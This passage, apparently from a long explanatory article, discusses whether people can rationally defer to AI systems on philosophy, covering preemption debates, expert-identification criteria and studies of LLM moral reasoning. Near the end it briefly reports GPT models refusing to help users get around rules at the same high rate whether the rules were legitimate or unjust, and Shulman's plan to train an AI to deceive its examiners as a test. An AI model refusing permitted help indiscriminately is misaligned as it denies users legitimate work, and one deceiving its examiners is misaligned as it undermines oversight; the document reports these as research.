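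Both camps object that authorities are not omniscient. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Maria Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should fly one leg of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him. But the instructor may never have considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

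Constantin and Grundmann, who defend a version of preemption, reply with the case of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees no comet. They say she may rely on her own observation, but only because she now has a method at least as good as the astronomer's, which takes the question out of the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose her authority in the same way if the layperson saw the comet and so confirmed the prediction. His complaint seems too strong, since an astronomer is not discredited when a layperson no longer needs her word on one point. But Constantin and Grundmann's reply does not cover Bocheński, who had no better method than the instructor, only reasons the instructor may have lacked.

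Dormandy argues that if you have a good reason for a belief and then learn that an authority shares the belief, the two reasons together usually support it better than the authority's word alone. Preemption requires you to stop relying on your own reason, which seems to leave the belief with less support. Defenders of preemption answer that the authority has probably taken your reason into account already, so using it again counts it twice. Jäger responds that "the authority believes this partly because of *r*" is a different reason from *r* itself. That is true, but two different reasons don't necessarily support a belief better than one. If the AI recommended taking one box because of the expected-value calculation, citing the same calculation doesn't make its answer more likely to be right.

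A better reply is that the user's assessment of the calculation can add something even when the calculation itself cannot. Two people who add up the same restaurant bill have the same evidence, but if they reach the same total, it is more likely to be correct. Likewise, the 93% in the worked example does not require the user to know anything the AI does not.

### Preemption as undercutting

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption as a case of undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that some evidence does not support what it seems to support. For example, suppose widgets on a conveyor look red to you, and then a colleague tells you that they are under red light. Their looking red is no longer evidence that they are red, though they may still be red. Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's verdict has a similar effect, because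 it indicates that someone has already evaluated your evidence better than you can.

Grundmann puts the argument in terms of degrees of confidence. If a layperson adds her own assessment to an expert's verdict, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the expert. The expert has most likely weighed all the relevant evidence rationally, including hers, so her departure is most likely irrational. Grundmann applies this only where she has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* also defends a restricted version, which allows rational disagreement with authorities in a limited range of cases.

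Even with these restrictions, the argument goes too far. A widget under a red light would look red whatever its colour, but the user in the worked example is more likely to hold her opinion if it is true. The AI's verdict therefore greatly reduces the weight of her opinion without eliminating it. Grundmann's own example supports this. He imagines an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. He says that if all the laypeople independently reach the same result, their agreement outweighs the expert's verdict. This could not happen if each layperson's opinion counted for nothing. If each were right 60% of the time, six who independently agreed would be enough to outweigh the expert.

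Grundmann classes the laypeople's agreement as social evidence, meaning evidence about what people think, which an expert's verdict does not screen off. But a user can also treat her own opinion as social evidence, as the verdict of one person who is right 60% of the time. A preemptionist who allows this can accept the 93% and 86% figures, and the two views would then give the same advice on such questions. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz go further in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption* and argue formally that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

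Preemption is more persuasive as a rule for people who weigh evidence badly. Lackey, though a critic of preemption, describes the kind of case that favours it, in which someone knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and that her colleague is excellent at it. If she weighs his judgement against her own, sexist assumptions may distort how she weighs them as well as what she thinks. A defender of the total-evidence view can reply that her unreliability is part of her evidence, and that an opinion no better than chance deserves no weight. That is right as a standard of good reasoning but less useful as advice, because the person who needs it would have to apply it with the same faulty judgement.

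### When the verdict seems outrageous

Lackey also objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against bad authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings are more likely than her own conclusions to survive her reflection, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Or a woman's pastor, whom she regards as an authority on morality, may tell her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her reasons, she has no reasons left for rejecting it.

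Jäger points out that the first case does not count against a definition on which an authority must really be in a better position, though he admits that this does not help people who pick the wrong authorities. Zagzebski would let the woman withdraw her judgement that the pastor is an authority. Grundmann thinks she cannot do this using reasons that his verdict has just replaced, just as you could not prove that the light is not red by looking harder at the widgets. Grundmann proposes instead that a verdict replaces only reasons within the authority's domain. The woman can then still point out that most other moral experts disagree with the pastor, and in other cases a layperson can point to a contradiction or to a conflict with another science. For example, if an expert at mental arithmetic announces that each of five friends owes €450 towards a €242 bill, the friends can reject the answer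 without any arithmetical skill, because they know that a share cannot exceed the whole.

Grundmann accepts a drawback of this solution, which is that the woman would have to believe the pastor if she lived in an isolated community where nobody had heard a dissenting moral expert. He replies that some verdicts that seem outrageous are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors in the hope of finding a car, and the host opens another door with no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but on average 85% of people in experiments do not switch. Someone who rejected every expert verdict that struck her as absurd would get this one wrong. Still, the pastor's case seems to be a bigger problem for Grundmann than Monty Hall is for his critics. On the total-evidence view, a strong impression that a claim is false carries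 some weight, but a mathematician with a proof and a simulation can easily outweigh it.

### Lange on deference to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies this debate to machines. Lange uses a definition from Jäger: an authority is in a substantially better position than you in some domain, and you correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help you reach your epistemic goals there. He calls an AI system that plays this role an "artificial epistemic authority". He thinks some systems may qualify because they already give reliable advice and, within narrow areas, make fewer errors than human experts. He also mentions that their reasoning, like an expert's, is often opaque to laypeople, but this similarity hardly helps them qualify as authorities.

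AI preemptionism, as he calls it, is the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He grants that the view is appealing, because some narrow systems do not tire, give reproducible results and improve faster than a human expert can. But he thinks three familiar objections to preemption apply more strongly to AI than to human authorities.

The objection that authorities are fallible is stronger for AI systems, because users see an excellent record but not the reasoning behind it. They may assume the system has already considered whatever they have in mind, and defer to it more completely than to a doctor. Lackey's worry about corrupt communities is also more serious, because automated systems can shape what people read without their noticing. Lange adds that these systems lack what usually helps people detect failure, such as hesitation, self-doubt or an accessible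 line of reasoning that someone could fault. The last objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own good reasons. A human authority can usually offer other reasons in return, but a doctor who adopts a diagnostic system's output may get only the diagnosis.

These points fit an image classifier better than a chatbot. A chatbot asked about Newcomb's problem gives many reasons and can also express doubt. The user then has to find out whether it expresses doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If it doesn't, its doubts are no more useful to her than the classifier's failure to express any.

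Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, he says, a user should withhold or revisit her deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
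3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Under the rule, the user otherwise "defers" to the AI. Lange claims that this account should help experts keep their skills, because they have to watch for the four conditions (whether people who rely on AI stay alert is an empirical matter). He says it also gives a reason for human oversight based on accuracy alone, and explains why distrust of an unproven system can be rational. He concedes that few current systems meet the standard, but suggests that medical imaging systems come close when they have a narrow task and rigorous clinical validation.

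### Does "otherwise defer" differ from preemption?

Lange presents his rule as an alternative to preemption, but it is very close to Grundmann's version.

| Lange: withhold deference if | Grundmann: a layperson may resist the verdict if |
|---|---|
| the question is outside the validated domain | the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field |
| there are signs of bias or recurring errors | the expert contradicts herself or another discipline |
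| a comparable authority disagrees | most other experts disagree |
| the user has reasons the AI plausibly missed | the layperson has evidence the expert lacks |

When none of Lange's conditions holds, the user adopts the AI's answer, and her own reasons make no difference to what she believes. A reason the AI has already considered does not count, as on Grundmann's view. Disagreement with the AI is not one of the conditions either. In the worked example, she should still choose the AI's answer when she disagrees, but the rule leaves out the fact that the AI is twice as likely to be wrong in those cases. For the rule to really be a total-evidence view, her agreement or disagreement would have to be able to change her confidence even when no condition holds.

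The views do give different answers when authorities conflict. Suppose a second AI, also right 90% of the time and with independent errors, contradicts the first. The two verdicts cancel out. On the total-evidence view, the user should then rely on her own opinion and be 60% confident in it. On the preemption view, each verdict would screen off her reasons, so it seems she should suspend judgement. Under Lange's rule, she should withhold deference, but the rule doesn't specify what she should believe instead.

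Conflict of this kind is common in philosophy. In Newcomb's problem, Lange's third condition holds if any philosopher on the other side is about as reliable as the AI. Even an AI that is 90% reliable overall could have such rivals. If philosophers are evenly split, at most half of them are right, which might suggest that none can match the AI, but the 90% may cover a whole class of questions and hide large differences within it. An AI that is right on all of 800 settled questions and on half of 200 contested ones is right 90% of the time overall, but its verdicts on the contested ones are no evidence at all. The first condition is also hard to escape, since people usually validate a system by comparing its answers with known ones, and contested philosophical questions have no known answers.

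The third condition also has a conservative effect. Grundmann says that a layperson can reject a philosopher's claim that there are no moral truths on the grounds that it is a minority view among experts. If an AI reached a correct conclusion that few experts held, its users could dismiss the conclusion for the same reason. To accept it, they would have to be persuaded by the AI's argument rather than rely on its authority.

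Users will meet the fourth condition less often on famous problems, where the AI has probably encountered most of the arguments they can think of. It matters more when someone asks whether to break a promise to a friend, since she knows things about the friend that she may not have mentioned. Lange suggests that she can give the AI the missing reason and ask again. Jäger thinks that philosophy differs here from virology, because a beginner's naive question can reveal a gap in an expert's thinking. Grundmann similarly says that even if one of the moral philosophers Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot was slightly more reliable, the other did not have to defer while each had insights they had not fully shared. He thinks deference would have been appropriate once they had shared everything. But his requirement that the evidence permit only one rational answer, which is not on Lange's list, might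 still rule it out.

Some philosophical questions meet none of the four conditions. Examples include whether a short argument is valid and whether a published paper relies on a certain premise. A user may defer to a well-tested AI on these questions, though they are also the ones she can most easily check herself.

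## How can anyone tell whether an AI is reliable about philosophy?

The worked example used an AI that is right 90% of the time without explaining where that figure could come from. A user deciding how far to trust an AI on Newcomb's problem has no known answers to check its record against, so they have to look for less direct evidence. People faced the same problem long before chatbots, whenever two experts told them opposite things.

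### Goldman's question

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert herself. She cannot rely on her own opinions, because she has none in the field or does not trust the ones she has. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind, and Goldman asks whether it has to be. He compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can check whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people who claim intellectual expertise.

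He counts someone as an expert only if they have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the subject than the vast majority of people. They must also know a substantial body of truths about it, so avoiding a few popular errors is not enough. Finally, they must be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
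2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
4. signs of interest or bias
5. the experts' track records

### The five kinds of evidence when the expert is an AI

A novice can use an expert's arguments in two ways. She may understand an argument and accept its conclusion for the reasons given. If she can't follow it, she may instead treat the expert's performance as a sign of competence, for instance when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman warns that the second method is tricky, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is. With a chatbot, this method is close to useless because the replies come quickly and read smoothly whichever side the chatbot is defending. A user who asks for a defence of one-boxing and then, in a new conversation, one of two-boxing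 will get capable answers to objections both times. The user can still use the first method, but it relies on her ability to detect a bad argument rather than on evidence about the AI.

Agreement from other experts can count for less than it seems to. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. On Goldman's account, a further expert adds support only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. It might fail if the followers chose their guru after comparing him with several rivals, because their choice would be some evidence in his favour even if they now repeat him word for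 word. AI systems that share training text are more like followers who never compared anyone, since nobody selected that text by testing its philosophical claims.

Credentials raise a different problem. A medical degree is a useful guide for patients partly because doctors can find out whether treatments work. A philosophy degree shows that its holder knows the literature and argues well, which examiners can agree on even when they disagree about Newcomb's problem. If philosophers graded AI systems on their answers, they would have to rely on what Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman discusses, calls direct calibration, which means judging someone's authority by comparing her opinions with one's own. One-boxers would give higher marks to an AI that takes one box, so a layperson reading their report would learn more about the graders' views than about the AI's reliability.

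Evidence of bias is easier to get from an AI than from a person. A novice can find out who pays a human expert, but she can also ask a chatbot the same question fifty times, changing one detail each time, without it remembering the earlier versions. If its verdict changes when she hints at her own view, something other than the merits of the case is affecting the answer. Such tests can reveal that an AI is unreliable, but an unreliable AI could still pass them. For example, an AI trained mostly on the work of philosophers who favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem might recommend two boxes every time, however the question was phrased.

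Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A layperson cannot follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether it happens on the day. An astronomer who has got many such predictions right deserves some trust on matters the layperson cannot check. Philosophy has almost no claims that a layperson can check in this way.

### Cognitive islands

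In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a domain a cognitive island if only its experts can evaluate other experts in it. A domain is an island when non-experts have no test for expertise in it and it is not linked to another domain that has such a test. Morality and aesthetics are plausible candidates.

The second condition is needed because many technical subjects meet the first. A layperson cannot test a structural engineer's equations, but she can see whether the bridge stands. Newcomb's problem has some links of this kind, to arithmetic and probability theory. An AI that multiplied 0.9 by $1,000,000 and got $90,000 would expose its own incompetence. The links do not extend to the choice between dominance and expected value, which is what the user wanted to know about. (Some people hope to build up trust in an AI's philosophy from its success in testable fields,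 which would amount to finding a bridge to the island.)

Nguyen rejects the extreme view that expert testimony on a cognitive island is entirely unusable. People have some ways to find experts there, but they can also fall into a "runaway echo chamber", in which their poor judgement leads them to choose bad experts, who then reinforce it.

This could happen with AI. Suppose a user compares two systems by asking each many contested yes-or-no questions and counting how often it agrees with her. One system is right 90% of the time and the other 30%, and all errors are independent.

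| User's own accuracy | Agreement with the 90% system | Agreement with the 30% system |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 54% |

A user who is right 60% of the time will choose the better system, while one who is right 40% of the time will choose the worse one. If the second user adopts that system's answers, she will be right only 30% of the time and will have a clever-sounding source supporting her answers. She would soon discover the mistake in a field with checkable answers, but on an island she cannot find out which row of the table describes her.

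### Why a survey of philosophers is not an answer key

The opinion of the profession may be a poor substitute for the missing answers, because philosophers can be closely divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected the views of nearly 1,800 philosophers on a long list of questions. On Newcomb's problem, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. Among those who chose a side, about 56% chose two boxes.

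An AI scored against the majority would get full marks for recommending two boxes. If one-boxing is correct, the scoring would be backwards.

A majority might still be some evidence, but how much depends on how reliable and independent the philosophers' judgments are, which the survey does not measure. If 100 philosophers split 56 to 44 for two boxes, and each judged independently with a 55% chance of being right, the split would favour two boxes by about 11 to 1. With a 45% chance, it would favour one box by the same ratio. But philosophers read the same papers and learn from one another, so their votes are not independent, and both ratios should be closer to even.

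Restricting the vote to specialists does not obviously help. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes more strongly than philosophers in general. But in the same survey, about 73% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of all respondents. The specialists may have understood the arguments better, or people who already believed in God may have been more likely to enter the field. Decision theorists may similarly have chosen a subject whose standard methods they already found appealing.

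*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early ethical AI system designed to advise doctors. A medical ethicist trained it on cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, by rating how strongly each of four duties applied and stating which response was right. The system then found a rule that fitted all her judgements and used it to predict what she would advise in new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Even a perfect score would have shown only that MedEthEx could predict its trainer's judgements, which might have been wrong.

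### May laypeople defer to philosophers at all?

Even if philosophers cannot supply an answer key, laypeople can reasonably defer to them on some things. Goldman recognises a weak sense of expertise, which requires knowing the literature of a field rather than the truth about its subject. Most philosophers are experts in this sense about their own specialism, so a layperson can reasonably take their word that a certain objection exists or that most people in the field think a certain argument fails. An AI could earn the same kind of trust, because anyone with a library can check its claims about books and papers against the originals.

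Expertise about the answers themselves is harder to establish. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that the case for artificial moral experts assumes that moral expertise is possible. Some of the evidence about humans is discouraging. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that changing the order of hypothetical moral scenarios shifted the judgements of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. If training in philosophy brought people much closer to the moral truth, one would hope that it also protected them from irrelevant influences such as the order of the questions.

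Philosophers can still help a layperson, since someone who cannot say which conclusion is true may be very good at finding flaws in an argument. On Newcomb's problem, the safest thing a layperson can learn from them is that both answers have serious defenders. An AI that mentioned only one answer would leave out the best-established fact about the question.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have tested AI systems on moral questions far more than on decision theory or metaphysics. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers of this kind dating from 2020 to 2025. Their own paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does not test any model. Of the 69 papers, 52 compared the AI's verdicts with some reference answer, 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Only 10 asked whether the verdicts were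 reasonable, in the sense of falling within acceptable moral bounds. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

The 52 papers come closest to measuring correctness, but their reference answers come from people, often crowd workers and sometimes experts. Snoswell and colleagues think moral ground truth is unattainable except in extreme cases. They add that combining many people's judgements into one answer key can produce nonsense. Suppose three judges agree that a woman acted wrongly only if her promise was binding and breaking it did harm. The first judge thinks both conditions hold, the second thinks only that the promise was binding, and the third thinks only that breaking it did harm. A majority then holds that the promise was binding, and a majority holds that breaking it did harm, but a majority also holds that she did nothing wrong, even though both conditions for wrongdoing were voted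 true.

Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to test whether a model is reasonable. On their account, a reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They found that none of the 69 papers investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict.

### Readers' approval

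Some of the most striking results measure how much readers like an answer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them that some came from people and some from GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The raters preferred GPT-4's evaluations on almost every measure.

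Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a stronger adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. American raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Dillion and colleagues had no right answers to compare the advice with, so the ratings for correctness measure how correct it seemed to the raters. Goldman's novice cannot tell which expert is right, and averaging the opinions of many novices does not help her tell.

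*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contest that included philosophers. In the first experiment, 590 raters compared pairs of responses to 12 published dilemmas. The responses came from laypeople and from six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the models did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. GPT-4o did best at identifying the morally relevant features of a case, with an advantage equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the lay responses.

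For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, and 586 raters judged the responses. Three of the models now did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. Professional philosophers also took part this time, and the raters did not score them significantly higher than laypeople on anything.

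Kilov and colleagues suggest that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers on these cases. But the raters were also laypeople, and they could have produced the same result if they were unable to recognise better moral reasoning. The selection of responses may also have favoured the laypeople, because for each case the researchers used the best of about five lay responses but the best of only three from philosophers.

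### Consistency

Consistency is easier to test because it does not require an answer key. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested it using 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate AI model rewrote the posts in ways meant to preserve the conflict, and two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten versions agreed that all of them did. Four models released between September 2024 and April 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

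| What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same question) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| Added a cue for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| Point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict, not after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

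(The last three rows are based on 100 unaltered posts. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives separately from the user's message.)

Some of these changes are defensible. In one post, a man whose girlfriend gets anxious from caffeine asked whether he was wrong to question her request for caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he did not think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. One could argue that being so sure of himself makes him a little more at fault. It is much harder to see why his share of the blame should depend on whether the model gives its explanation first.

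The figures set an upper limit on how reliable the models can be. If each conflict has a single right verdict, a model that gives two different verdicts on the same conflict is wrong at least once. The models changed 22.8% of their verdicts when the explanation came first, so at least 11.4% of all the verdicts in that comparison were wrong, and average accuracy was at most 88.6%. The figures don't set a lower limit, because a model that blamed the narrator every time would be perfectly consistent, however often it was wrong.

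The last row is the most relevant to ordinary users, who seldom give a chatbot a list of permitted verdicts. Given only the story, the models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when they were told to give a verdict first. In another 21% they gave no verdict. The 55% is rough, because an AI model sorted the free-form replies into categories and human annotators often disagreed about which category fitted. But the drop in blame is large, so a model's score on a structured test is a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation.

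Models designed to reason at length before answering were not much steadier. The four that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts. For three of these models, the researchers could read the reasoning and note where it included rechecking the conclusion or considering another interpretation. Verdicts agreed across formats in only 38% of cases where such rechecking appeared every time, compared with 76% where it never appeared. Users of these models therefore have some reason to treat visible rechecking as a sign of an unstable verdict, though a stable verdict can also be wrong.

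### Quality of reasoning

MoReBench, a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, tests a model's analysis of moral dilemmas as well as its verdicts. For each of the 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers wrote a rubric listing the points a good analysis should cover. An AI judge then decides which points the model's answer covers. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underestimate the models. The philosophers had to list everything relevant, whereas the models had to write an analysis, which need not mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

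| Model | Coverage when writing a rubric | Score when writing an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The comparison is fairer, but the scores are suspiciously close. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant moral considerations. Another explanation is that a long list of fairly generic points will cover most of what a philosopher lists. If so, the test does not separate good reasoners from mediocre ones.

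The models' rubrics also included many points missing from the philosophers' rubrics. Across 100 cases, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as steps the person could take. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not be substantive moral considerations.

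They also blame the wording of the philosophers' rubrics. Under the benchmark's rules, each point should be one that most good answers would include, but they judged 44% of the points too specific. GPT-5.4 rewrote these points and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Part of the increase may be a fair correction, since some of the original points combined several requirements. But looser requirements are easier to satisfy, and AI systems did both the rewriting and the scoring, so any blind spot they share with the tested models would go unnoticed. After the change, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9%.

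Even a perfect rubric score would not show that an answer is correct. A rubric for Newcomb's problem might require an answer to set out the expected-value and dominance arguments and distinguish causes from signs. Two answers could do all of this equally well but disagree about whether to take one box or two. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubric method cannot test whether a recommendation coheres with the considerations behind it.

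### Lazar's optimistic assessment

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay published by the Cosmos Institute in July 2026, Lazar says he thinks AI systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". The essay summarises his group's research, including three papers discussed above that he co-wrote, so it is not independent support for those papers.

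In a further test, Lazar's group generated 1,000 cases, asked models to identify the morally relevant features, and then added irrelevant material. The models picked out much the same features as before, which suggests that the weakness in the earlier 12-case experiment was specific to those models or cases. Lazar admits that the test may not be demanding enough, although a very small model failed it badly. A model that overlooked the same important feature both times would also do well, because the test measures consistency.

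Another test checked whether a model's preferences are coherent. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each better than the one below it, and had models choose between each rung and a series of unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should favour the higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant scored 10%. Lazar had expected the best models to do better. He regards coherence as the main unsolved problem, because current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question.

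Lazar's group also asked models to help users get around rules, some legitimate and others unjust or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate for both kinds of rules, which Lazar attributes to the company's training policy rather than to a lack of ability. If he is right, a developer's policy can affect what looks like a moral judgement, and a novice would want to know about a comparable influence on a human expert.

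The newest models that these papers name, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026. Developers have since released more capable models, which may reason better and change their verdicts less often. But Lazar avoids assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, and counts a response as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. By that standard, an AI could reasonably recommend either one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

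## Can trust earned on checkable questions carry over to philosophy?

People can test an AI on chemistry, mathematics and forecasting, and several writers hope that trust earned there can carry over to philosophy. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, offers the fullest set of proposals in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but he does not say when. He ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates.

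He is optimistic partly because something similar has already happened to humans. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for getting Newcomb's problem right, but it still left them with a general ability to reason. He thinks they have used it to learn some things that nobody can check, such as that stars continue to exist after moving too far away for anyone to see. A reader commenting on Forethought's site replied that this belief comes from physics and not from armchair reasoning. Physicists have tested their theories on the stars they can see, and those theories give no reason for a star to vanish when it passes out of view. That is a good model of how trust might carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones, but no tested theory implies that a person facing Newcomb's problem should follow expected value rather than dominance.

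### The grading ladder

Bentham's Bulldog's own proposal is a ladder on which each generation of AIs grades the next:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach.
2. Developers modify the AIs to score higher, until some of them are better at philosophy than most human philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that, and so on.

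This works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they can, because it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is very good than to do philosophy at his level. But Parfit's readers also know his reputation and have decades of published replies to consult. A grader on the ladder would have to judge an unfamiliar argument without either. One commenter on the post found the assumption far from obvious. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Bentham's Bulldog, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, also doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

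In mathematics, a student who could never have found a proof can often check it line by line. The student can check some steps of a philosophical argument the same way, but the hard part is usually deciding whether a premise is plausible, and this takes much the same judgement as writing the argument.

Graders may also mark down answers that are better than their own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated less accurate models because it marked their answers correct when they made the same mistakes it did. It underrated more accurate ones because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. If models graded this way were then used to grade others, the process would stop at the level of the original graders.

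Bentham's Bulldog tries to avoid this by telling graders to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, except when it is so wrong that there must have been a serious mistake, such as that the Earth is flat. But philosophers disagree about which conclusions are that bad, and even a slight bias can add up. Suppose half of the first AIs favour one box in Newcomb's problem and half favour two, and both groups reason equally well. The graders pass 55% of the one-boxers and 45% of the two-boxers, and each new generation takes over the views of the AIs that passed. If every later set of graders has the same bias, 88% of the AIs will favour one box after ten rounds, even without any new arguments.

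The ladder could also work as intended without settling which philosophical positions are true. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, better grading would produce more skilful defenders of both positions. He thinks this is unlikely because enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and enough competence in philosophy may let them see that some moral theory is true. But biologists could compare their theory with fossils and living species, so their agreement did not come from competence alone.

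### Shulman's plan

The proposal that Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. In his summary, it goes as follows:

1. Train several AIs to follow different rules of reasoning. One might give intuitions more weight, for example, while another prefers simple theories to theories that fit the data more closely.
2. Test them on questions with known answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
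3. Put philosophical questions to the most successful AI and trust its answers.

Shulman described the idea in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because anyone could hide the answers they wanted in a large one. One of his sample rules is to ask whether you would still accept an argument if it helped the other political side. He thinks a single rule can make a large difference. By his account, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them, but far more do when journals agree to publish studies before the results are known. He would also train an AI to deceive its examiners, to test whether applying the rules exposes the deception.

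The plan assumes the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this may be false. Success in checkable subjects may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may also require starting from the right intuitions.

Newcomb's problem shows how trust earned on checkable questions could fail to carry over to philosophy. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on how much each group wins on average, and they agree that the choice cannot change what is in the boxes. They make the same forecasts, so no forecasting contest could distinguish an AI that favours one box from an otherwise identical AI that favours two. If the winner of the contest favoured one box, its record would be no reason to do the same.

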